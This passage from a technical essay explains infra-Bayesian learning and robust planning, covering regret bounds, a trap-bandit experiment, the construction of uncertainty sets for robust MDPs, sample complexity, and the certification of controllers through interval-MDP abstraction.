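In the urn, let x be the probability of black before the draw, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Yellow then has probability 2/3 − x, so after the player hears "not yellow", the offset is 100(2/3 − x). The two bets are worth

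red: 100/3 + 100(2/3 − x) = 100(1 − x)

black: 100x + 100(2/3 − x) = 66.7

The worst case for red is x = 2/3, which gives $33. Black is still worth $67, so the player keeps to the plan. This holds in general because, for each member of the set, the value of the remaining part plus the offset equals the whole plan's value at the start. The agent therefore takes the minimum over the same numbers as before and gets the same answer.

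The price is that the choice depends on something that can no longer happen. If yellow had paid nothing, the offset would be zero and the player would bet on red. Someone who cares only about what is still possible will find it odd that a prize already out of reach should decide between red and black. A defender would reply that an agent whose preferences change in a predictable way can't carry out its best plan, so it ends up with a guarantee of $33 when it could have had $67. (Rectangular sets avoid the conflict. The urn's set isn't rectangular, because a single unknown proportion determines the odds in both branches.)

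If the credal set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every choice and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues tested this on four two-arm problems, and their agent with a single distribution matched an ordinary Bayesian agent exactly.

### How fast such an agent can learn

Kosoy's thesis gives an algorithm that is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what nature does within it:

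1. Among the remaining hypotheses, find the one with the highest worst-case value, and the arm that attains it.
2. Pull that arm until the average outcome is informative enough to narrow down the hypotheses substantially.
3. Discard the hypotheses that fit the average badly, and return to step 1.

If an optimistic agent earns as much as the best remaining hypothesis predicts, it has no regret. If it earns less, the outcomes contradict that hypothesis, and the agent can rule it out along with similar ones.

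Kosoy proves that the robust regret of this algorithm grows no faster than √N over N rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore falls to about a tenth when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. The number of arms can be infinite, and the reward need not vary smoothly from one arm to the next. The proof relies on four assumptions:

- A hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of each arm, not the shape of the distribution.
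- The restrictions are linear equations, such as "trips to the beach and the cinema add up to this number on average".
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply.
- A fixed number of parameters describes all the hypotheses, and the equations are linear in those parameters.

The second assumption excludes inequalities such as "this arm yields at least 0.5", which would be useful to a worst-case planner. This doesn't matter with finitely many arms, because existing algorithms for adversarial bandits already achieve √N regret. With infinitely many arms, Kosoy shows that the unavoidable regret can grow much faster. As the equations in one of the thesis's examples come closer to being inequalities, its growth rate approaches N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the space of arms. The exponent is 0.8 for D = 11 and 0.98 for D = 101, at which point the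 agent effectively doesn't learn.

However, learning can be much faster when hypotheses that recommend different arms also predict clearly different outcomes. The regret then grows only with the logarithm of N.

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory from linear equations to hypotheses of any form. They define a coefficient that measures how much an agent must lose per round while it cannot tell the remaining hypotheses apart. Some algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T^p, for a p below 1, if the coefficient shrinks fast enough as the agent's predictions become more precise and the agent can estimate outcomes well enough, but no algorithm can achieve this if the coefficient shrinks too slowly.

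The estimates come from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts contradict it. The forecasts always keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning forever, and the forecasts must eventually agree with every true hypothesis. Another bettor always bets that rewards will be lower than forecast. Without this bettor, the forecasts could stay too high. For example, suppose a true hypothesis implies only that an arm's reward is at least 0.7. If the reward is actually 0.8, the market could keep forecasting 0.9 without contradicting the hypothesis.

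The same paper also studies robust learning in MDPs. The agent plays T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. At every step, nature picks the distribution of the reward and next state from a set that the agent doesn't know. The hypotheses are all the robust MDPs of this size in which nature can keep the expected reward over the rest of an episode at or below 1. Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of H√(S³AT), again up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), but it did not assume this limit on rewards.

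These rates describe the long run. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode, the bound is about 447√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. If an episode is worth at most about 1, the bound guarantees an average shortfall below 0.1 per episode only after T reaches 20 million. Real agents may learn much faster than this upper bound, but this is hard to check because the algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

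Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for the case in which the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations whose solutions cut through the ball of outcomes at a definite angle instead of just touching it. The algorithm's regret is about √T, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

An earlier version of the algorithm pulled each arm in blocks of fixed length n. The agent learned something new in at most about log n of the blocks, each of which added up to n to the regret, and each of the remaining T/n blocks added about √n. The total regret is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), and is then also about T^(2/3). The improved version ends a block as soon as the outcomes deviate enough from what the agent expected. Kosoy and Pathak say that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, found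 this improvement from their notes, and that AI models drafted the proofs in the appendix under their direction. The paper dates from October 2026, so other mathematicians have had little time to check it.

The tractable case is also narrow. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball, as happens when the outcomes are a finite list of events with unknown probabilities. It also becomes hard in general if the arms fill a polytope. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak give another example in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

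### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and compared it with Bayesian agents in a game with two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent doesn't know which arm is which, or whether the world is safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported losses are consistent with a 1% chance per pull and runs of 100 pulls. With those values, a pull of the 0.7 arm earns on average 9.6 less than a pull of the other arm in a risky world, and 0.4 more in a safe one.

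All the agents started with equal prior probabilities for which arm was better. The Bayesian agents also had a prior probability that the world was risky. Some of them were greedy, always taking the action with the highest expected reward, and others used posterior sampling. The worst-case agent had no prior over whether the world was risky and guarded against both possibilities. The table gives regret against the best policy for the true world, not robust regret.

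| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
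| 1% | Worst-case | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In this game, the worst-case agent learns which arm gives more reward so that it can avoid that arm. In mostly risky worlds, it pulled the trapped arm once in the median run. The greedy Bayesian with the correct prior did exactly as well. With the wrong prior, the greedy Bayesian pulled the trapped arm about 64 times in the median run, and 65% of its runs had a catastrophe.

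A prior causes this only if it puts the probability of a risky world below 4%. The better arm is then worth pulling, because the expected gain of 0.4 in safe worlds outweighs the expected loss of 9.6 in risky ones. A Bayesian who started at 10% or 50% would have been cautious from the outset. The test therefore needed a low prior, and used 1% in a setting where 99% of worlds were risky. This mismatch is extreme but not absurd, since a designer who has never seen a trap might well start at 1%.

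In mostly safe worlds, the worst-case agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian with the correct prior. It took the poorer arm in 99 of 100 pulls, and it would keep losing 0.4 per pull however long the game lasted. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret still grows linearly. Linear growth here is consistent with the √N theorems, which concern robust regret. The worst-case value of the game is 0.3 per pull, and the agent earns that much, so its robust regret is about zero.

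The agent also handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes and a small set of hypotheses. These problems have no states, so no action can affect what the agent can do later.

### Traps with no way out

The most serious objection to learning by trial is that a single action can ruin everything that follows, and that last restriction rules out such actions. In the trap bandit, the agent loses 1,000 in a catastrophe and the game continues. The bandit theorems also assume that the agent can choose afresh in each round, and the theorem for robust MDPs assumes that it can start again in each episode.

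Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors, which lock behind it. One leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to nothing. The agent has two hypotheses, one for each door being the rewarding one. Whichever door it chooses, it gets nothing under one hypothesis. If it tosses a coin, it loses half the total reward on average. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to time under at least one hypothesis, whatever algorithm it uses. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents face the same problem. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which the original series now recommends to newcomers, introduces traps like this one, together with learnability, in that ordinary setting before it turns to credal sets.

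Optimism makes it worse, though. In the earlier choice between a certain 0.9 per step and a machine that earns 1 but may be liable to break for good, an optimistic learner that treats "sound" and "fragile" as separate hypotheses runs the machine to find out which is true. With the same figures as before, it loses 73 on average if the machine is fragile. If a single hypothesis allows for both kinds of machine, the agent never runs it, so it has no robust regret but gives up 10 if the machine was sound.

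The designer has to decide in advance which dangers the agent may learn about through trial and error and which it must always guard against, and the regret theorems don't help with that decision. A Bayes-adaptive planner can weigh the danger against the value of the information, but only if its prior is reliable.

An agent can also learn from someone who already knows how to avoid the traps. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter analyse such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent has a Bayesian belief over models of the world. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and then finds the policy with the best worst case over these models. A higher threshold brings in more models and makes the agent more pessimistic. Because the agent would explore very little by itself, it hands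 a decision to a mentor, such as a human, when the mentor seems likely to do better than its own worst-case plan.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They also prove that, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing any unprecedented event of a given complexity. The designer doesn't have to list the bad events or define "bad", and the proof doesn't assume a finite number of states.

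This answers the objection about traps only where a competent mentor exists. The guarantee covers only unprecedented events, so it gives no protection against a kind of accident that has already happened. It also applies equally to good and bad events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing new disasters will avoid causing new successes too. The agent is not yet practical, because Cohen and Hutter have a tractable version only for very simple classes of models.

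## Where the uncertainty set comes from and what robustness costs

A planner can build an uncertainty set from records of past transitions. If the planner expects the transition probabilities to change, choosing the set's size takes judgement, because past data can't show how large the change will be.

### From counts to a set

Suppose a planner has tried an action n times in one state and counted how often each of S possible next states followed. The observed frequencies p̂ estimate the true distribution p, and the standard uncertainty set contains every distribution within a chosen L1 distance, or radius, of p̂. The radius should be as small as possible while the set still contains p with high probability.

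The L1 distance between p̂ and p is twice the largest error that p̂ makes about the probability of any group of next states. Leaving out the empty group and the group of all states, there are 2^S − 2 groups. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a frequency strays from its probability, the frequency of any one group is too high by ε/2 or more with a probability of at most exp(−nε²/2). The chance that this happens for at least one group is at most 2^S − 2 times as large. Setting that equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

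radius = √[ (2/n) ln( (2^S − 2) / δ ) ]

The planner needs an uncertainty set for every state-action pair, and all the sets must contain the true transition probabilities simultaneously, so it divides the allowed failure probability δ among the pairs. With 10 states and 5 actions, 95% overall coverage allows each of the 50 pairs a failure probability of 0.05/50 = 0.001. The last column of the table gives the worst-case value, at γ = 0.99, of a machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks and has never broken in the data.

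| Samples per pair | Radius | Probability nature can move | Worst-case value of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.083 | 10.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.026 | 28 |

If data were collected repeatedly, all fifty sets would contain the true distributions at least 95% of the time. Whenever they do, every policy earns at least its worst-case return. The 95% figure assumes that the recorded transitions are independent draws from probabilities that don't change.

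After 10,000 steps without a breakdown, a planner using the best estimate values the machine at 100, while the robust planner values it at only 28. Much of this caution comes from Hoeffding's bound, which is very loose for rare events because it must also hold for events that happen about half the time, whose frequencies fluctuate most. A planner could instead bound each next state's probability separately. Even if it divides the 0.001 chance of error among ten next states, 10,000 safe steps rule out a breakdown probability above 0.092%, and the machine is then worth at least 92.

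The radius also grows roughly with the square root of the number of states. A radius of 0.1 takes about 2,800 samples per state-action pair in the ten-state problem, or 140,000 in total. With 100 states and 5 actions, the same radius takes about 15,700 samples per pair, or nearly 8 million in total.

### Likelihood and Wasserstein sets

In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui keep every model under which the observed counts are not too improbable. This amounts to limiting the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the observed frequencies to the candidate model, whereas the Kullback-Leibler sets described earlier limit it in the other direction. Those sets exclude any event missing from the data, but a likelihood set allows it some probability. For example, after 100 steps without a breakdown, the usual 95% threshold allows a breakdown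 probability of up to 1.9%.

That threshold relies on a large-sample approximation. If the machine's true breakdown probability is 2.5%, it has an 8% chance of surviving all 100 steps, in which case the set excludes that value. Coverage is therefore below 95%. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) criticizes likelihood sets for this lack of finite-sample guarantees.

*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Derman and Mannor, 2020) considers a setting in which each episode has a newly drawn transition model. Its uncertainty set contains distributions over models, and the set's radius is measured in Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The paper proves a finite-sample guarantee, but the radius shrinks only like n^(−1/m), where n is the number of samples and m is the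 number of state-action pairs. With 50 pairs, halving the radius takes about 10¹⁵ times as much data. The paper also gives a lower bound that is easier to compute, which subtracts a penalty from the average return over the estimated models. With the paper's general constant, the penalty is the same for every policy, so it lowers the guarantee without changing which policy the planner chooses.

### A valid bound without coverage

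An uncertainty set can give a valid lower bound on a policy's value even if it almost certainly excludes the true model. The robust Bellman equation uses the lowest average of one particular value function V over the models in the set. The bound is valid if, for each state and action the policy uses, this minimum is no higher than the true average of V. A confidence region ensures this for every V, which is more than the bound requires.

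In an example from Petrik and Russell, three of ten observed transitions go to the first state, two to the second and five to the third. With a uniform prior, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with weights 4, 3 and 6. If the third state is worth 1 and the others 0, only the third state's probability matters, and under the posterior it is above 0.29 with 90% probability. A set containing a single distribution, with 0.29 on the third state, therefore gives a valid 90% lower bound of 0.29. For the same data and confidence, the L1 formula gives a radius of 0.90 and a bound of only 0.05.

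This shortcut needs a prior because it treats V as fixed. For a Bayesian who has seen the data, V is a fixed list of numbers and only the true model is uncertain. Without a prior, the guarantee concerns all the data sets that could have been observed, and V changes with the data.

Petrik and Russell turn the idea into an algorithm called RSVF, which builds the set and the plan together:

1. Start with some value function V.
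2. For each state and action, draw models from the posterior and find the number that the true average of V exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(SA), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions.
3. Find the smallest L1 ball that contains, for every V considered so far, at least one distribution whose average is no higher than that number.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these sets, which gives a new V. If the sets are also low enough for the new V, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and return to step 2.

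The loop may never stop, in which case the planner can use a Bayesian credible region instead. This is the smallest L1 ball around the average posterior model that contains the true distribution with the required probability.

Petrik and Russell tested these sets on a single transition with five possible next states, worth 1 to 5. They drew the true model from the prior, generated 200 data sets of each size and asked for 95% confidence. The RSVF bound was too high in about 5% of cases, as intended. The bounds from the credible regions and the Hoeffding sets were never too high, so they were more cautious than requested. Planning on the average model gave no useful guarantee.

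In complete MDPs, no robust method gave an invalid bound, not even RSVF. An earlier version of the work, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), found that the RSVF bound was almost twice as tight as the credible region's in an invasive species control problem. It attributes the remaining conservatism to splitting δ among the states, approximations in building the sets, and rectangularity.

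The single-transition test drew the true model from the prior, which made the prior accurate by construction, so the test can't show what a bad prior would do. The results were also scored by the gap between the guaranteed return and the best return under the true model, which measures how tight the bound is rather than the return the policies achieve.

### Why the shape matters

Two sets with the same coverage can give very different bounds, depending on which errors they allow. Suppose a planner has 100 samples of a transition to five states and wants 95% coverage for that transition alone. An L1 set lets nature move up to 0.18 of the probability from the best state to the worst. An interval set, which limits the error in each probability separately, lets nature change each one by up to 0.16.

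If the states are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the L1 set lowers the average by up to 0.72 and the interval set by up to 0.98, because the intervals allow probability to shift between two pairs of states at once. If four states are worth 0 and the fifth −5, only the fifth state's probability matters, and the loss is up to 0.89 with the L1 set and 0.81 with intervals. With 100 states, the L1 set would allow an error in the bad state's probability three times as large as the intervals do.

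*Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) gives each next state its own weight. Changes to the probability of a heavily weighted state count for more towards the limit on the set's size. The weights are highest for states whose values lie far from the middle, so the set is narrowest where errors would do the most damage. The paper compares unweighted and weighted sets on three standard problems: RiverSwim, inventory management, and balancing a pole on a cart. The table shows the guaranteed returns at 95% confidence, with unweighted sets first and weighted sets second.

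| Set | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, L1 | 2,278 / 21,591 | 295 / 419 | 23.9 / 26.4 |
| Bayesian, intervals | 2,210 / 17,943 | 158 / 251 | 23.6 / 26.2 |
| Hoeffding, L1 | 490 / 655 | 184 / 233 | 3.5 / 24.7 |
| Hoeffding, intervals | 490 / 7,156 | 124 / 242 | 22.9 / 26.0 |

Weights helped in every row. Among the sets that need no prior, weighted intervals did best on all three problems. These results suggest that whether interval sets are a poor choice depends on the problem and the weights, although Nilim and El Ghaoui had argued against them as very poor descriptions of statistical error.

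However, a higher guarantee is an improvement only if it still holds, and Russel and colleagues don't report how often their bounds failed. Their formulas for sets built without a prior are valid for weights fixed in advance. A planner who takes the weights from a value function estimated on the same data would need to show that the guarantee still holds, or estimate the value function on separate data.

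### Radii chosen by hand

All these radii shrink as data accumulate, because they cover sampling error. This is wrong for a planner who trains a robot in a simulator and fears that real floors are more slippery. With a million more simulated steps, the planner could estimate the simulator's probabilities almost exactly but would still learn nothing about the real floor.

Designers in this position usually pick a radius themselves. In the coin-betting experiment described earlier, Panaganti and Kalathil used two radii, neither of which came from data about coins. The first was 0.4 in total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance. The estimated chance of heads was 0.6, so the uncertainty set included coins that land heads as rarely as 20% of the time. The second was 0.2 in chi-squared distance, Σ (q(s′) − p̂(s′))² / p̂(s′), which allows the chance of heads to fall to 38%.

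A designer can justify a radius by trying several. On FrozenLake, a game where an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into the water, Panaganti and Kalathil compared radii from 0.1 to 1.6. They tested each policy in altered versions of the game, and the policy for radius 1.2 won most often. (Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so these radii are presumably L1 distances.) But this method requires a simulator of the altered world, and a designer who has one could train the agent in it instead.

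With a hand-chosen set, the policy is guaranteed its worst-case return only if the new environment lies within the radius. Attaching a confidence level to that condition requires data on how such environments have differed before. When the planner faces both estimation error and a shift in the probabilities, the two radii add. If a planner knows last year's probabilities to within an L1 distance of 0.05 and expects them to shift by at most 0.1, a radius of 0.15 covers both.

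### How many samples a robust policy needs

Even with a hand-chosen radius, the planner has to estimate the nominal model at the centre of the set. Suppose it can sample any transition from a simulator, and the goal is a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best attainable. Without the worst-case requirement, finding a near-optimal policy takes a number of samples that grows like SA/((1−γ)³ε²).

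Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* that, apart from logarithmic factors, total-variation sets never need more samples than an ordinary MDP. Once the radius σ exceeds 1−γ, they need fewer, by a factor of σ/(1−γ), because the worst-case model can move a share σ of the probability to the worst state at every step. This effectively shortens the planning horizon and limits how much state values can differ, so errors in the estimated model matter less. With rewards between 0 and 1, no state can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ(1−σ)) above the worst one. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, that limit is 9.2, compared with 100 in an ordinary MDP.

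For chi-squared sets, by contrast, learning a robust policy takes more samples than learning an ordinary one, by a factor of 1/(1−γ) at a radius of about 1. If a breakdown has an estimated probability p, its worst-case probability in a set of radius σ is p + √(σp(1−p)). With σ = 1, an estimate of one in 10,000 becomes about 1%, which at γ = 0.99 cuts the value of the machine from about 100 to 50. Because an estimate of zero stays at zero, a robust planner needs enough samples to tell whether a breakdown is very rare or impossible, which hardly matters to an ordinary planner.

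Sample-complexity bounds for Kullback-Leibler sets have improved a great deal. Panaganti and Kalathil's upper bound included a factor of exp(1/(1−γ)), which is about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99 and came more from their proof technique than from the problem. Other researchers later removed this factor, but their bounds depend on the smallest positive probability in the nominal model. Wang and colleagues tightened those bounds and showed that very small sets need no more samples than ordinary planning. For larger sets, the number of samples needed depends on the radius and on that smallest probability. The table gives examples at γ = 0.99, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

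| Uncertainty set | Samples needed, relative to ordinary planning |
|---|---|
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared, radius 1 | 100 |
| Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.1, smallest probability 0.01 | between 11 and 64 |

When a Kullback-Leibler uncertainty set is so large that it includes models making any possible outcome certain, the planner only has to learn which transitions are possible. The number of samples needed then falls to about 1/p_min per state-action pair, where p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability, regardless of the horizon.

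An uncertainty set that requires few samples isn't necessarily a good choice. With total variation, robust planning is easier partly because worst-case transitions give most policies similarly low returns. A policy within ε of the best worst-case return may still be far from the best return under the true transition model.

### What caution costs in practice

The safe-or-risky choice illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the planner has tried the risky action 100 times. It can take the risky action whenever its estimate of the risky return, 10p, is above the safe return of 6, or only when a 95% lower bound on p is above 0.6. The table gives each rule's return, averaged over the possible outcomes of the 100 trials.

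| Rule | True p = 0.7 | True p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 6.98 | 5.98 |
| Lower bound from exact binomial probabilities | 6.63 | 6.00 |
| Lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality | 6.30 | 6.00 |

With this much data, caution improves the result by 0.02 if the risk is bad. If the risk is good, caution worsens the result by 0.35 with the tighter inequality and 0.68 with the looser one. With only ten trials, the best-estimate planner does worse when p is 0.5, averaging 5.83, so caution helps more.

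In larger problems, researchers usually measure how well a policy performs when the environment changes. In Nilim and El Ghaoui's path-planning example, an aircraft had to avoid storms, and the robust strategy had a much better worst-case travel time. *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, by Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, describes the model. Each of several regions is either stormy or clear. A new weather report arrives every 15 minutes, and the planner then picks the next grid point to fly to. The planner builds a 95% likelihood set from counts of past weather changes.

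Forecasts at the time detected 28% of storms and had a false-alarm rate of 75%, while the US aviation authority wanted at least 80% detection and at most 20% false alarms. Standard practice was to avoid every region with a predicted storm. An ordinary MDP planner reduces delays compared with that practice because it can route an aircraft towards a storm that may clear and turn it away later. The benefit of robustness is the improvement over this ordinary planner. The likelihood set protects against having recorded too few storms, but not against a season in which storms behave differently.

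In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) make an agent more cautious after training. They trained agents on two simulated robots, an arm that reaches for targets and a one-legged hopper. At every step, their method uses the agent's learned model to simulate possible action sequences and shifts each predicted state, within a fixed radius, towards lower value. It then chooses the actions that do best under these shifts. The designer can therefore set the level of caution without retraining the agent.

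They changed the hopper's mass and friction and the arm's damping and gearing, and ran 20 episodes for each of five trained agents. In every case, performance fell less than the original agent's did. When they ran the planner without the adversarial shifts, most of the benefit disappeared for the hopper, but replanning alone accounted for a good part of it for the arm. This kind of check is needed when a robust planner also does more search than the planner it is compared with, since the extra search may explain the gain.

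The method has no formal guarantee, because the shifts minimise the value of the original policy instead of the robust one. It also depends on knowing where the learned model is unreliable. Herremans and colleagues cut a simulation short when several learned models disagreed about the next state, and without this cut-off the arm did worse than with no robust planning. They chose the radius by raising it until performance in the unchanged environment collapsed, then adjusting the cut-off and trying again. The radius therefore reflects how much caution the agent could tolerate rather than an estimate of how much the environment might change.

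Planning took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds per step for the hopper, depending on the graphics processor, and 0.014 to 0.024 seconds for the arm. The hopper timings are for simulations 20 steps deep. Herremans and colleagues list a depth of 40 among their settings, so the full method would probably be slower.

### Should a planner with fixed data be pessimistic?

A planner that can't collect more data must decide how to treat actions it has rarely tried. Chenjun Xiao and colleagues, in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021), studied this question for bandits, where the planner picks one action from a list after seeing a fixed number of trials of each. Their rules score an action by its average reward plus b/√n, where n is the number of times it was tried. A negative b makes the rule pessimistic, a positive b makes it optimistic, and b = 0 gives the plain average.

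They proved that all these rules are minimax optimal, meaning that each has the smallest possible maximum regret, up to a constant factor, over all the reward distributions that might be true. This seems at first to remove the case for pessimism, since an optimistic rule does just as well by the kind of standard a worst-case planner uses.

The result holds because every rule has its own bad case. In the earlier example with twenty risky actions, each tried ten times, a planner that relies on the observed averages does badly because all twenty actions succeed only half the time. If one of them instead succeeds 90% of the time, that planner picks it about four times in five and averages about 8.2. A pessimistic planner still takes the safe action and gets 6, because with 95% confidence that all twenty bounds hold, even ten successes in ten tries give a lower bound of only 55%.

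The best reply is that records often come from people who were trying to do well, so good actions tend to have many trials and bad ones few. Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang, in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2021), proved that a pessimistic planner's shortfall depends on how well the data cover the states and actions that the best policy would visit, so poor coverage elsewhere does no harm. Paria Rashidinejad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), and showed that picking the action with the highest average can fail badly on such data because of the winner's curse.

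Xiao and colleagues don't dispute this. They propose a different criterion that accounts for how hard it is to estimate the best action's value in each problem, and show that it can justify pessimism. I find the argument from the source of the data more convincing, because a planner can check it. That argument gives no reason for pessimism after a randomised trial that tested every action equally often. In that case b/√n is the same for every action, so the pessimist, the optimist and the planner that trusts the averages choose the same action.

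## Whether worst-case bounds can certify a safety-critical system

A mathematical certificate is a proof that a policy meets its specification with at least a stated probability, for example that a drone reaches its landing site without crashing at least 95% of the time. Certification is a regulator's decision to accept a system, based on evidence that can include proofs, simulations, tests and documents. A worst-case return is a valid certificate if the uncertainty set contains the true model, but certification also requires persuading the regulator that it does.

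### From a physical system to an interval MDP

A drone's position and speed vary continuously, so a planner can't list a transition probability for every state. The usual remedy, abstraction, divides the state space into finitely many cells and treats each cell as one state of an interval MDP. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) showed how to do this from recorded transitions when the system's equations of motion are unknown. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) turned the method into a software tool.

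In one of DARSY's test problems, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright. The state is the pendulum's angle and speed, which DARSY divides into a grid of 200 by 200 cells. The motor has three settings, and the goal is a small rectangle of nearly upright, slow-moving states.

For each cell and motor setting, DARSY runs a simulator many times from the centre of the cell and records where the pendulum is one step later. The policy will also use that setting at other points in the cell, where there are no samples, so the planner needs a Lipschitz constant L to cover them. If two copies of the system start a distance d apart and receive the same motor setting and random disturbance, they must be at most L·d apart one step later. So if every point in the cell is within h of the centre, every possible landing point for a given disturbance is within L·h of the observed one. DARSY draws a box of that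 size around each observed landing point.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 boxes lie entirely inside a target cell and another 100 overlap its edge. Wherever the pendulum starts in its cell, between 600 and 700 of the sampled disturbances would take it to the target. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, allows for sampling error at both ends and gives a probability between 0.57 and 0.73 at 95% confidence. A million samples in the same proportions would still leave a range of about 0.60 to 0.70, because the remaining width comes from the size of the cells.

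The planner then solves the interval MDP by robust value iteration, with no discounting and no intermediate rewards. Goal cells keep a value of 1 and dangerous cells a value of 0, so the value V(s) of any other cell is the probability of reaching the goal while avoiding danger under the worst transition probabilities the intervals allow. These probabilities can change each time a cell is visited, which suits this problem because the pendulum may enter the same cell at a different point each time.

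To use the result on the real system, the controller looks up which cell the system is in and applies the action chosen for that cell. If all the intervals are correct, the real system succeeds with probability at least V(s). This depends on an assumption at each step:

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Cut the state space into cells | All points in a cell have the same status: goal, danger or neither |
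| Sample transitions | Disturbances are independent and their distribution never changes |
| Extend each sample to the whole cell | The Lipschitz constant is not too low |
| Use a simulator for the samples | The simulator behaves like the real system |
| Run the policy | The controller always knows which cell the system is in |

Samples alone can't establish the Lipschitz constant, because the system could behave quite differently between the sampled points, however many there are. Badings and colleagues suggest getting the constant from expert knowledge or from worst-case reasoning about a model with unknown parameters. Estimating it from data is also possible, but requires further assumptions about smoothness. For a walking robot whose foot may or may not catch on a step, there may be no finite constant.

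### The gap between certified and simulated success

Nazeri and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that had to drive through a maze to a parking space. They used 200 million recorded transitions and 144 cells. Building the interval MDP took about 72 minutes, and finding the policy took less than a second. At first the certificates were worthless, because the planner had to use one control input throughout each large cell. Dividing each cell into nine parts, each with its own input, gave useful bounds. With 121 possible inputs, the data provided only about 1,275 samples for each combination of part and input.

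The stated confidence of at least 95% that the whole interval MDP is correct may be optimistic. The method uses the same samples to choose the best of the 121 inputs and to compute the intervals, but the confidence calculation allows for errors only in the intervals the method keeps. This is another form of the winner's curse. DARSY avoids the problem by treating every input as a separate action and allowing for errors in all the intervals.

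Badings and colleagues ran DARSY on 13 problems at 99.9% confidence and simulated each policy 1,000 times. The table shows some of their results for interval MDPs. The middle columns give the certified probability of success for three sample sizes per cell and action, and the last column gives the simulated success rate of the policy built from 1,000 samples.

| Problem | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples | Simulated success |
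|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| Vehicle steering in three dimensions | 0.356 | 0.918 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Keeping one temperature in a safe range | 0.021 | 0.302 | 0.548 | 0.993 |
| Pendulum with Gaussian noise | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.622 | 0.108 |

In the hill problem, nearly all of the gap seems to come from an event that never appears in the data. DARSY considers only the cells near the observed landing points and counts a transition to anywhere else as a failure. Even if none of n samples goes elsewhere, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the probability of such a transition is about 24.9/n per step. The 24.9 is ln(2 × 32.3 million / 0.001), because the tool divides its 0.1% allowance for error among 32.3 million intervals.

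With 10,000 samples, the possible failure rate is therefore about 0.25% per step. A journey of 105 steps would then succeed with probability 0.77, which matches the certificate. With 100,000 samples, the same journey gives 0.974, which matches as well. (Badings and colleagues don't state the length of the journey, but they do blame the weak bound on the many steps it takes.)

Collecting this many samples is possible only in simulation. With about 250,000 cells and three actions, taking 10,000 samples for each cell-action pair requires 7.5 billion transitions. A real car making one transition per second would take 238 years to collect them.

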